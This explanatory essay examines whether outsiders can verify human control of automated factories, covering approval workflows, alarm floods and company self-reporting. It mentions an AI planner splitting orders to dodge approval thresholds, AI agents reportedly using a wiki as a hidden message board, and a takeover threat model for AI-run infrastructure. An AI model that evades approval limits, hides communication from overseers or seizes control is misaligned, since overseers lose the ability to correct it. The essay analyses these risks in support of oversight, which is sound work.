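# Whether outsiders can verify that automated factories remain under human control

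## Automated factories and what companies say about who controls them

An automated factory is a plant in which machines do most of the physical work and software directs much of what they do. Some plants can run for hours, days or weeks with nobody on the floor. Engineers call this lights-out production, because machines can work in the dark, and call such a plant a dark factory. Few plants run this way all the time. More often, a workshop has staff during the day and leaves its computer-controlled cutting machines running overnight or over a weekend. In the morning, people remove the finished parts, load new material and repair anything that has broken down.

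Companies that build or run highly automated plants often give an assurance of human control, which is their word that people, not software, have the final say over what the plant does. Outsiders have to decide how much weight to give this assurance. An outsider is anyone who relies on it without running the plant, such as a regulator, an auditor, an insurer, a customer, a trade union or a foreign government.

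To find out who controls a factory, one has to ask which decisions software makes, and at what level of the plant. The number of people on the floor is not enough to tell, because a dark factory may exactly follow programs that engineers wrote and tested months earlier, while a plant with a thousand employees may take its daily schedule from software that nobody overrules.

### The control layers

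Modern plants run on a stack of systems. Each layer sends targets to the layer below and receives measurements back. A separate safety system operates alongside the stack. The paces in the table are typical orders of magnitude and vary considerably between industries.

| Layer | What it settles | Typical pace |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and machine controllers | Whether a motor turns, a gripper closes or a valve opens | Thousandths to tenths of a second |
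| Plant-wide control | Speeds, temperatures, hand-overs between machines, alarms on operators' screens | Seconds to minutes |
| Production software | Which job goes to which station, with which parts, and what record each unit leaves | Minutes to a shift |
| AI planner | Which orders run when, and which ones wait if material or capacity runs short | Hours to days, sometimes minutes |
| Safety system (separate) | Whether a machine may move at all | Well under a second |

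A machine controller is a rugged industrial computer. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. People can't approve each movement at that speed, so human control at this level means control over who writes the program, who may change it, and whether the machine is running the approved version.

One layer up, plant-wide control shows readings from many controllers on screens, where an operator can change a target speed or respond to an alarm. Production software assigns work and keeps records. The AI planner is the newest layer. In older plants, a human planner does this job, usually with conventional scheduling software and a lot of experience. The layers can overlap, because one vendor's product may cover two of them, and an AI planner can have permission to write its schedule directly into the production software.

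The safety system includes emergency-stop buttons, door switches and light curtains (beams that trip when somebody reaches through them), all wired to separate controllers. When a person presses the button or crosses the beam, the system brings the machine to a safe state. Designers keep the system independent so that a fault or bad instruction elsewhere cannot keep the machine moving. It can stop an arm from striking a worker, but it cannot detect that the arm is building the wrong product or that the production schedule contains three times the usual quantity of an item. A plant can therefore have an excellent safety system and still leave every production decision to software.

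The claim that "a person decides" is most believable at the planning layer, because a person has plenty of time to judge tomorrow's schedule but no time to judge a controller's next step. The planning layer is also where a single decision has the widest effect.

### What the machines do in factories that build robots

The standard example of a dark factory predates today's AI. Since 2001, the Japanese robot maker FANUC has run a plant near Mount Fuji where robots assemble other robots around the clock. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, in IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), describes it as operating without lights, heat or human supervision. According to accounts from the early 2000s, it made about 50 robots per 24 hours and ran unattended for up to 30 days at a time. People came in after those runs, so "without human supervision" is somewhat overstated. Engineers had also specified the work in advance,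 since nothing like the AI planners of 2026 existed in 2001. People could therefore be largely absent from the factory floor and still have determined nearly everything that happened there.

The publicity for the humanoid robot factories of 2026 is bolder. UBTECH, a robot maker listed in Hong Kong, started production at a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives the plant's capacity as 10,000 industrial humanoids a year and reports that a robot can leave the line every ten minutes. According to Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (2026), UBTECH announced on the messaging service WeChat that the plant fully realises a model of robots building robots.

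Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that UBTECH's Cruzr robots unstack, palletise, load and carry alongside human operators. For final assembly, Kanchwala lists driverless vehicles, rotating worktables, power-assist manipulators and robot arms that can share a workspace with people. A power-assist manipulator normally bears the weight of a part while a worker guides the part into place. If UBTECH uses the term in the usual way, people still do some of the assembling, and the humanoids mostly fetch and carry.

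The stated capacity also suggests a plant with a single day shift. At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift a day for about 208 days. A line running at that pace day and night would produce more than 52,000 a year. However, UBTECH may expect long stoppages or have chosen a cautious figure.

UBTECH has not needed anything like that capacity so far. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to KrASIA's *UBTech's full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026). Even before the Liuzhou plant opened, UBTECH reported in a stock exchange filing that it could build more than 6,000 a year as of the end of 2025. Sales in the first half of 2026 ran at less than a third of that rate. In the same filing, the company described its Walker S robots' factory work as field trials. This work included carrying bins, sorting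 and assembling parts, and inspecting quality. The filing covers 2025 and the WeChat post covers a newer plant, so they do not contradict each other. But the filing's more cautious wording is probably the better guide, because a company answers to investors and a regulator for what it files with an exchange.

Even the number of robots sold varies by source. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts worldwide shipments for the first half of 2026 at about 19,100, of which the Chinese firms AgiBot and Unitree shipped roughly 14,300. That leaves about 4,800 for all other makers, yet Gasgoo reports that UBTECH alone sold 16,123 humanoids in those six months. UBTECH's total probably includes small consumer models that TechNode's figure leaves out. "Automated" is a much vaguer word than "humanoid", so companies probably differ at least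 as widely in how they use it.

Liuzhou also has what UBTECH calls a "smart brain", developed with the German engineering company Siemens. The system schedules work orders, directs materials to the stations, monitors quality, and tracks each robot's parts and test data by serial number. Among the control layers, this is production software with some planning on top. Neither Gasgoo nor Kanchwala reports whether anyone approves a schedule before it takes effect.

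The public claim about XPENG, a Chinese carmaker that is also developing a humanoid robot called IRON, is stronger but has less support. *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026), an October post on the trade blog Electrical Technology, announces automated production of IRON robots at the "world's first" factory of its kind. By then, FANUC's robots had been assembling robots for 25 years, and UBTECH had made a similar claim a month earlier. The announcement is good evidence of how the industry wants people to see these plants, but it doesn't reliably show which steps on XPENG's line still need human workers.

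Tesla has said more about how many robots it plans to make than about how it will make them. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced "early production" of the Optimus humanoid at Fremont, California, on an earnings call on 21 October 2026. Musk said that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line capable of making a million robots a year, and that reaching that rate would take "a year, maybe longer". The forecast that TechNode cites puts world shipments of humanoids at 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, so Tesla's line at its planned rate would make twice the projected world market of 2030. These figures don't show how much of the work people would do, since a million robots a year could come from a nearly empty building or from one with thousands of workers.

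### The Siemens plant in Erlangen

The most useful public example of an AI planner at work is the Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, in southern Germany. About 1,000 people there make drives, frequency converters and other industrial electronics. In January 2026, Siemens and the American AI chip maker NVIDIA announced that they would build "the world's first fully AI-driven, adaptive manufacturing sites", with Erlangen as the first blueprint (Siemens and NVIDIA, 2026). In October they showed what they had built so far.

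Planners at the Erlangen plant used to weigh capacity, materials and delivery dates from experience. In an October 2026 release, Siemens describes a new procedure. When orders arrive, an AI agent generates several production scenarios, calculates how each would affect a set of performance measures, and shows the results to the planners. A digital twin, a software copy of the entire plant, tests the proposals before anything changes on the floor. Siemens says this could cut costs by up to 20 percent.

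Siemens writes that the agent "supports" the planning process, which implies that a human decides, but it never states outright in the release that a person must approve the plan. The explicit statement comes from journalists. According to *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen*, a report by the German news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, a person ultimately settles the plan in dialogue with AI agents. The report uses the German subjunctive for reported speech, which lets reporters pass on what somebody told them without vouching for it. Two days later, Леви (2026) dropped the attribution and stated the claim as fact in *Окончательное решение остается за человеком* ("The final decision remains with a human"), a piece for the Russian radio station Kommersant FM.

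These accounts appeared within three days of one another and describe the same demonstration, so they probably all come from one company presentation. The statement could still be true, since it would be odd if a plant with experienced planners had already cut them out ten months into a trial. But the only public evidence that a person decides at Erlangen is the companies' word, and it doesn't show what deciding involves. Planners could truthfully say that the final decision was theirs while having very different amounts of power. A planner who can throw out every option and draw up another plan has a good deal. One who picks from three options that the software has generated, ranked and tested has less, and one who has forty seconds to click "accept" has hardly any.

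The assurance also covers only production planning. Siemens says it uses more than 100 AI algorithms at Erlangen, across production, logistics, quality inspection and maintenance. Engineers used to need physical circuit boards to train the camera system that inspects them. Now they train it on photorealistic images, some of flawless boards and some of defective ones, which AI generates before the first board exists. People set up the system, but software then judges the boards, so "a person decides" does not describe inspection, though leaving the judgment to software may well be better.

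Siemens writes on its page about the partnership with NVIDIA that the two companies hope to develop digital twins that can handle engineering and optimization on their own, in real time and "without human intervention". This is an aim for the digital copy, not a description of the shop floor, so it doesn't show that nobody is in charge at Erlangen. Levi likewise calls the fully autonomous factory a goal for the future. In their January announcement, however, Siemens and NVIDIA described an "AI Brain" with which factories can test improvements virtually and "turn validated insights into operational changes on the shopfloor". They mention no approval step between the test and the change.

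A person may well settle the schedule in October 2026, as the companies say, but the same companies are working on technology that would reduce that person's role. Their assurance and their aim are compatible as long as they refer to different times. An outsider who accepted the assurance in 2026 would therefore need some way to learn when it had stopped being true.

Cedrik Neike, the Siemens board member responsible for its factory business, said factories could so far automate 30 or 40 percent and that 70 or 80 percent becomes possible with AI, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung. The newspaper does not specify what these are percentages of. Tasks, working hours and production steps would each give different figures, and none of them measures who makes the decisions.

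Siemens also uses its Erlangen factory as a showroom for software it sells, and receives around 3,000 customer visits there a year. Prospective buyers want to hear about autonomy and savings, while employees and the public presumably prefer to hear that people remain in charge. Siemens has a commercial reason to say both, so neither message is strong evidence by itself.

### Why outsiders want to know

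The most immediate concern is worker safety. At Liuzhou, mobile robots carry loads among human staff, and a schedule change can alter what a heavy machine does near a worker. Machinery law in the EU and elsewhere already requires manufacturers to address part of this risk before they sell a machine. More automation can also reduce injuries. Walsh argues in IMD that removing people from dangerous places protects them far better than managing their contact with machines. A dark factory may therefore be the safest kind for workers but one of the hardest for outsiders to see into, because no employees are on the floor to notice changes.

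Customers worry instead that if software plans the work, chooses the parts and approves the finished product, one error can affect all three steps before a person checks anything. Insurers are exposed to the same risk. If planning software can change what machines do, so can anyone who gains control of it, whether a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or another AI system. A government might also want to know whether a factory abroad could switch from making household robots to making military ones overnight, and who could order the change.

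In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought look further ahead, to what could happen if AI becomes able to do most mental work. They suggest that AI would at first direct human workers. Better individual performance, better-run firms and a move of office workers into manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then gradually replace the workers. Once machines could do every job in the economy, including making more machines, robot factories could build more robot factories. This replication would take a whole network of plants working together, since no single robot would copy itself.

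The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively guess that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, the first doubling would take around a year. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock, as robots get cheaper to make. If it doubled after every three, a middle value, the first eightfold increase would take three years and the next eighteen months. They worry that a country in the lead could gain a decisive military advantage, and that AI systems in charge of new physical infrastructure could overthrow human rule more easily.

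Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They found no trustworthy data on how fast robots get cheaper as production grows, and they base their guess that raw materials will not slow that growth mainly on economic history. Nothing at Liuzhou or Fremont comes close to the loop they describe, because a plant that assembles robots still depends on other factories for its chips, motors and steel.

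In the sequence Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI first takes over directing the work while people still do most of it by hand, and factories without workers come later. This part of their argument is relevant to existing factories even if the rest is wrong. If they are right about the order, someone watching for factories to empty of workers would miss the earlier change, which would happen in a planning office, perhaps one much like Erlangen's, while the factory floor looked the same.

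Governments have begun to ask for human control in general terms. On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He warned that AI may soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

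The compact is so far only a proposal, and it concerns AI in general, not factories specifically. Of its provisions, the call for independent checks would change the most for a plant like Erlangen, where outsiders now have only the companies' description to rely on. Before anyone could properly check the statement "the final decision remains with a human", it would have to be split into smaller claims about authority, information, stopping, fallback and completeness, each of which a test or a record could show to be false.

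## What has to be true for people to be in control

The companies' assurance contains five narrower claims, and each of them can be false while the other four are true.

| Claim | Meaning | What would make it false | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A named person decides every change above a stated level of consequence | A change above that level takes effect without that person's decision | Software permissions, records of changes and approvals |
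| Information | That person sees the true state of the plant in time to decide | A screen shows a valve open when it is shut, or shows the truth too late | Independent measurements to compare with the screen, time stamps |
| Stop | People can halt the plant by a route its AI cannot block | The stop command passes through software that the AI can alter | Wiring and network plans, live tests |
| Fallback | Staff can run the plant, or shut it down safely, without the AI | Nobody on the shift knows how, or only the AI has the data they would need | Drills without the AI, training records |
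| Completeness | No machine, connection or activity lies outside what the firm has declared | One undeclared machine, connection or production run | Inspections, accounts of power, materials and finished goods |

An invented factory illustrates the claims. It has 120 robots and runs eight-hour shifts with two supervisors on each. In one shift, its AI makes 3,000 changes to the plant's work, such as moving a job to another station, bringing an order forward or swapping one part for an equivalent. It sends 400 of these to the supervisors for approval. The other 2,600 take effect without anyone looking at them.

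That may be a sensible arrangement, but the company can't make the authority claim until it says what separates the 400 from the 2,600. Without a stated level of consequence, no change could count as a breach. The level also has to be hard to get around. If only orders for more than 500 units need approval, an order for 600 can avoid it by being split into six orders for 100. Planning software that gets better results when it avoids delays could end up splitting orders this way without anyone intending it. And the company would have to say what happens when nobody answers a request. If the change goes ahead after five minutes, the authority claim is false for every request that timed out, because the supervisor didn't make the decision.

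A stop button is not enough to establish the stop claim. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI agents, counts it as an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". An emergency stop on one robot halts only that robot. If the planner then sends the robot's work to the next station, the plant keeps making the item the supervisor wanted to stop. To stop the invented plant, its supervisors would need a way to cut off the planner's instructions to all 120 robots at once.

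Completeness differs from the other claims because a single hidden machine would disprove it, and clean inspections can only make a hidden machine less likely, however many there are. The other claims also depend on completeness. If the planner has an undeclared connection to the production software, changes can pass through it without reaching the supervisors, and the approval records will still look perfect.

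### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight", terms that companies and lawmakers often use interchangeably. Control happens before or during operation and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight reviews what has already happened or sets policy from above, and is meant to detect failures, correct them or give people a reason to avoid future ones. Some oversight also helps with prevention. For example, an automatic monitor might alert an engineer to an unusual reading, but the engineer still needs control to intervene and prevent a failure.

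In the invented plant, a supervisor who approves a change before it takes effect exercises control. The engineers who set a rule that rejects any order over 500 units also exercise control, even though none of them is there when the rule applies. A manager who reviews yesterday's changes exercises oversight. Whether oversight is enough depends on whether people can undo the damage. They can correct a badly ordered queue the next morning, but they may not be able to recall a shipment that has left the country.

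Manheim and Homewood show that a person's role in the same factory can be described differently depending on where one draws the boundary of the system. In their example, machines make a product and a human inspector accepts or rejects it. If the machines are treated as one system and the inspector as another, production runs without people and the inspector oversees it from outside. If both are treated as a single system, it has a "human in the loop", the usual term for an automated process that includes a person's decision.

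They treat the choice between the drawings as a management decision that can influence how a firm runs and documents the system. But it also means a firm can gain a human in the loop by redrawing a diagram. Under either drawing, the inspector can keep a faulty robot from leaving the building but has no say in whether the plant should be making robots.

Manheim and Homewood give a firm no credit for merely stating that a human is in the loop. They want the firm to argue that its method of supervision is good enough for a particular risk, and to write down what the person does, which conditions the method depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. They also warn that supervision that works for one use can fail when the system is used differently. For example, a self-driving car may rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, which fails when parents use the car to send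 children to school alone. A factory that adds an unstaffed night shift to a supervised day shift could have the same problem, even if its software stays the same.

Their paper reviews other work and proposes a framework, but it doesn't measure how often a human in the loop turns out to be useless. Measuring that requires looking at what happens to people who supervise machines.

### What happens to people who watch machines

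Bainbridge (1983) described much of the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from chemical plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but, as Bainbridge noted, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Alarms can monitor the plant instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarms stop working.

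Taking over is harder still. A practised operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and then can't tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the corrections. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build, and an operator responding to an emergency alarm has not had that time. Bainbridge reported that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

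Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. The planners at Siemens's Erlangen factory used to work without an AI agent, so in 2026 they could probably do so again. Their successors may only ever have chosen between plans that an AI drew up, and might not be able to work without it. If so, the fallback claim would have become false simply because people retired, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment.

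Even if people never got bored or lost their skills, they would struggle to check the software's decisions. A company installs software because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can, and then asks a person to check it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the person can't follow the reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge argued that if people really had to check the details, the computer would have to decide by methods and at a speed that they could follow, even where that was less efficient. A company that bought an AI planner for its speed may not want to slow it down.

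People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses it together with anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Planners at Erlangen start from the agent's scenarios, which seems likely to lead to anchoring. Siemens could test for it by having planners, on some days, sketch their own plan before they look at the agent's.

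### Too many alarms

Operators can also fail because they have too much to look at. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. For hours, liquid had been flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* adds that the screens gave no proper overview of the process, and that people tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

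The operators at Milford Haven did not have an accurate picture of the plant, so the information claim was false. No software could overrule them and they were free to shut the unit down, so they were in control by the standards of most company assurances. But without accurate information, their authority and their ability to stop were of little use.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, has since published EEMUA 191, now the standard guide to alarm systems. The first edition came out in 1999. The fourth, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024), adds material on remote sites, which may make it more useful for factories with nobody on the floor. The engineering company ABB gives the guide's main targets as less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the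 first ten minutes of a major upset. In the last minutes at Milford Haven, alarms came at about 25 times the upset limit. ABB also reads the guide as saying that managers who have failed to bring alarm rates down to a reasonable level can't hold an operator accountable for missing an alarm. The same reasoning should apply to the named person in an authority claim, who may otherwise take the blame for decisions that nobody could have made well.

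Alarm floods still happen. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, received 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before a fatal fire in September 2022. That is an average of more than five a minute, about five times the rate in IChemE's example.

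Under its written alarm policy, the refinery had judged performance by a single figure averaged over a month. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* records the Board's advice to stop relying on that figure and to analyse each flood separately. A monthly average can hide a flood. A 30-day month contains 4,320 ten-minute periods, so a control desk could receive all 3,712 alarms in one night and another 600 over the rest of the month, and still average just under one every ten minutes. The refinery has since told the Board that it now measures floods daily as well as monthly. An outsider should be equally wary of a factory that reports only the average time its supervisors spend on an approval.

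### People who supervise AI agents

An alarm signals that something may be wrong, whereas an AI agent, which plans and carries out a task in several steps, more often presents a finished plan and asks permission to continue. Mitchell and colleagues argue that repeated requests cause approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them. As the agent takes over more of the work, its users also get less practice at the judgments needed to supervise it. The Mitchell paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence is early and comes from tasks like essay writing, so it doesn't show how quickly a factory planner's judgment would decline.

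For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised the coding agents they regularly used at work. Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it ran, though some glanced over it. They put more effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan with the agent, and reviewing the finished code.

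Even that review relied on shortcuts. Several developers assumed the agent had done what its plan described, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They did this because they had divided the work into small pieces that were easy to test, and because they found it hard to read large amounts of code they hadn't written. Some developers were much stricter. One who worked on a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how the code worked.

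The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents have also improved a lot since mid-2025, which could make their mistakes rarer but also harder to spot. Still, the developers were experienced, understood the technology better than most factory supervisors will, and had good reason to look for errors. Factory supervisors may take versions of both shortcuts. They may assume that the plant followed the approved schedule, or that a plan must be sound because it worked in the digital twin. But if the twin has the same wrong valve position as the control screen, a plan that works in the twin will still fail on the factory floor.

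### What an approval can prove

The two supervisors in the invented plant split 400 approval requests evenly, so each handles 200 in 480 minutes. If they have no other duties and take no breaks, they have 2.4 minutes for each request.

For comparison, the automation company Emerson reports that, according to EEMUA 191 and two related standards, an operator can manage at most about 12 alarms an hour over the long run. That figure is based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the guidance. It is only a rough guide to how many approvals a supervisor can handle, because an operator has to work out what is wrong after an alarm, while an approval request comes with a proposed answer. This saves time but also encourages the supervisor to agree.

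In practice the supervisors would have less than 2.4 minutes per approval. A method that HSE (2001) published for assessing control-room staffing requires that skilled operators can gather information and intervene whenever necessary, and that phone calls, visitors and paperwork distract them as little as possible. If these distractions took up half the shift, each approval would get 1.2 minutes. Requests would also bunch together, and careful decisions would matter most at those times. A breakdown on one line could easily force the planner to reschedule everything around it, and if 200 requests arrived within an hour, each supervisor would have 36 seconds per request.

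Whether 2.4 minutes is enough depends on the change. A supervisor can confirm in seconds that a replacement part has the right number, but may need much longer to work out how moving one large order will affect forty others. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes on average. Two supervisors could then check only 96 of the 400 changes in a shift, and the company would need nine supervisors to check them all. It could instead tell the AI to send only the 96 most important changes, but the other 2,904 would then take effect without anyone seeing them, and the company would depend on the AI, or on whoever wrote its rules, to recognise which changes were important.

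The results wouldn't show whether the supervisors were checking the requests, either. If four of the 400 requests were bad, a supervisor who approved everything without reading it would still be right 99 percent of the time. Careful supervisors with an excellent planner would also approve nearly everything, so a log full of approvals could come from either kind of supervisor. To tell them apart, someone would have to know how often the supervisors catch bad changes.

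An approval at this pace proves that the software waited and that somebody with the right login clicked a button. That is some evidence for the authority claim, because a person had the chance to refuse. It is very weak evidence for the information claim, because it doesn't show that the person understood what they were approving.

Cutting the number of approvals isn't clearly an improvement. Bainbridge's argument also implies that operators who deal with frequent alarms at least stay familiar with the process, and that the most reliable systems may need the most training because their operators rarely have to step in. A supervisor who handles 200 requests a shift may judge each one badly and still understand the plant better than one who handles five.

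The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed suggest that people's time is better spent setting limits before the work begins. Engineers at the invented plant could block the planner from adding a product or customer, or from exceeding a weekly quantity. People would then approve changes to those limits, perhaps twice a month, with a day to consider each one. Manheim and Homewood would count this as control, although they point out that fixed limits are enough on their own only where people can define in advance everything the system must not do. A company that worked this way might have far fewer human decisions to show an outsider than one with 400 approvals a shift, even though people might have more control over its plant.

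### Whether safety systems matter more

A safety engineer might reply that outsiders who care about people getting hurt should focus on inspecting the safety system rather than verifying human control. The people who approve the planner's decisions can get tired or bored, or defer to the planner, while a safety device such as a light curtain doesn't depend on their attention or judgment.

Existing practice gives this argument a good deal of support. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers hazardous sites that count a person's response to an alarm as protection against a major accident. If a site claims that the alarm and response reduce the risk by a factor of ten or less, HSE puts them in a low-integrity class. To claim more, the site has to treat the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the operator's equipment as a full safety system, under a stricter standard.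 Under that standard, a site can claim factors in the hundreds or thousands for automatic systems if it designs and tests them well enough. Bainbridge also held that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. At Milford Haven, people with the power to shut a unit down used their discretion to keep it running.

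The engineer is largely right about worker safety. An inspector with one day to work on preventing injuries should probably spend it on the guards, sensors and emergency stops rather than the approval screen.

However, a safety system protects against hazards that its designers knew about and could describe as a measurable limit. The failings that HSE listed at Milford Haven included modifying the plant without assessing the possible consequences. An AI planner that keeps changing what a factory makes, and how, could create new hazards in the same way. If the invented plant switched to robots with larger batteries, the light curtains would still work as well as before, but they would not protect against a battery fire.

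A safety system also does not determine what the plant makes, for whom, or on whose orders. The 120 robots could build machines all night for a customer the company's directors had never heard of, and no sensor would trip. Engineers can write fixed rules for part of this problem, such as a list of approved customers, but then somebody has to decide who may change the list. Foreign governments and customers both need to know who may change it.

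A company that says a human controls its factory also has to name that person. If an intruder uses a stolen password or a manager secretly redirects production, a human is still making the final decision, so the company's assurance could be literally true.

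## What companies report about themselves

Most of what outsiders know about who controls a plant comes from the company that runs it. This self-reporting takes at least six forms, which cover different claims and vary in how much a reader could check.

| Form | Claims it usually covers | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Authority, in general words | Whether it matches the company's filings and later statements |
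| Site tour | Information and stop, if the hosts demonstrate them | Only what happens in front of the visitors |
| Code of conduct | Authority and stop, as rules the company sets itself | Whether the rule exists and who is responsible for it |
| Annual filing | Authority, and fallback where the company lists its business risks | Whether it agrees with earlier filings and with what the company tells customers |
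| Incident disclosure | Whichever claim failed | Dates, and the accounts of anyone else the incident affected |
| Internal audit report | Any of the five | Almost nothing, unless the company shares it; then its scope, dates and unresolved findings |

Even the figures in a press statement can be impossible to disprove. A saving of 2 percent at Erlangen, for example, would be consistent with the "up to 20 percent" that Siemens advertises. Journalists, not Siemens, wrote that a human makes the final decision there, so if that turned out to be false, Siemens could reply that it had never published the claim.

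A code of conduct describes how people ought to behave, so breaking it doesn't make it false. It could forbid unapproved schedule changes while the company's software made them every night. An annual filing carries more risk for the company because, in the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, can bring a case over a false statement in one. SEC staff also question companies about their filings, and in 2025 they sent comment letters about AI disclosures, as Donahue notes on the law blog The D&O Diary.

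Incident disclosures are easier to believe than most company statements, because a company rarely gains by inventing a failure. But companies choose when to disclose them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about AI agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. Internal audit reports probably contain the most useful detail, since auditors write them for managers who need to know what is wrong, but that also gives companies a good reason not to publish them.

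Any of these reports can mislead readers if the company lies, selects what to show, or is wrong about its own systems.

### Daihatsu's safety tests

Daihatsu, a Japanese maker of small cars that belongs to Toyota, lied about safety tests for decades. In April 2023 it admitted that it had rigged side-collision tests, which it learned from a whistleblower's report, according to Claims Journal (2023). An outside committee then found irregularities in another 174 items across 25 categories of test. The irregularities involved 64 models and three engines, including some that Daihatsu no longer made, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). On the day the committee reported, Daihatsu suspended shipments of every model it was making.

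In some airbag tests, Daihatsu used a different control unit from the one in its mass-produced cars. It also filed false reports on headrest impact tests. The oldest case dated from 1989, 34 years before the disclosure, and Fortune (2023) reports that the problems became more frequent from 2014.

Toyota owned Daihatsu, sold 22 of the affected models under its own name and knew a great deal about crash testing, but it wrote that it had not been aware of what was happening in Daihatsu's certification work. The committee blamed managers who lacked expertise and a workplace that was hard to see into. "Even if irregularities or deceptions were committed, they would not be detected," it wrote, according to AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*. If an owner in the same industry could miss this, a customer or insurer relying on a brochure has little chance of detecting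 it.

Most of the cars met the rules anyway. Toyota reported one possible exception, a model whose doors might not unlock as the law requires after a side collision. In the other cases, the companies' checks found that the cars met the standards, and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland Japan confirmed that those checks were valid. People can therefore fake evidence for a true claim. A factory manager who was sure that the staff could run the plant without AI might sign off a drill that never took place. Even if the manager was right, the drill record would be worthless as evidence.

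Daihatsu appointed the committee itself, but the committee's findings were severe. The chair had been president of the Tokyo District Court and another member had been a senior official at the transport ministry, according to The Sun Daily. A company can evidently commission an honest investigation of itself, though Daihatsu did so only after a whistleblower had left it little choice.

### Demonstrations with hidden operators

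A company can also mislead people without saying anything false. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids mingled with guests and served drinks at an event near Los Angeles. Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and that the robots would "walk among you", PC Gamer reports. According to unnamed people cited in The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), employees stationed elsewhere oversaw many of the robots' interactions with guests, but the robots used AI to walk without outside control.

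Tesla did not advertise the remote operation, as Fortune (2025) notes, but it doesn't seem to have tried hard to hide it. When a guest asked the robot behind the bar whether someone was controlling it, a voice replied, "Today, I am assisted by a human." Entrepreneur's *'Not Yet Fully Autonomous'* adds that a Tesla employee with a signalling device stood near each robot. Guests who didn't ask had to guess which movements came from software and which from a person in another room. The question of whether the robots were remotely operated came up again in December 2025, when an Optimus fell over during a demonstration. Two months earlier, Musk had said that a robot practising martial arts was "AI, not tele-operated".

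Tesla's guests saw robots but couldn't see the people controlling them. Visitors to a factory face the reverse problem. A visitor to Erlangen might watch a planner study the agent's scenarios and choose one, but couldn't tell whether the software would have gone ahead without the planner. Faking human control may even be easier than faking autonomy, since it takes only a person at a screen.

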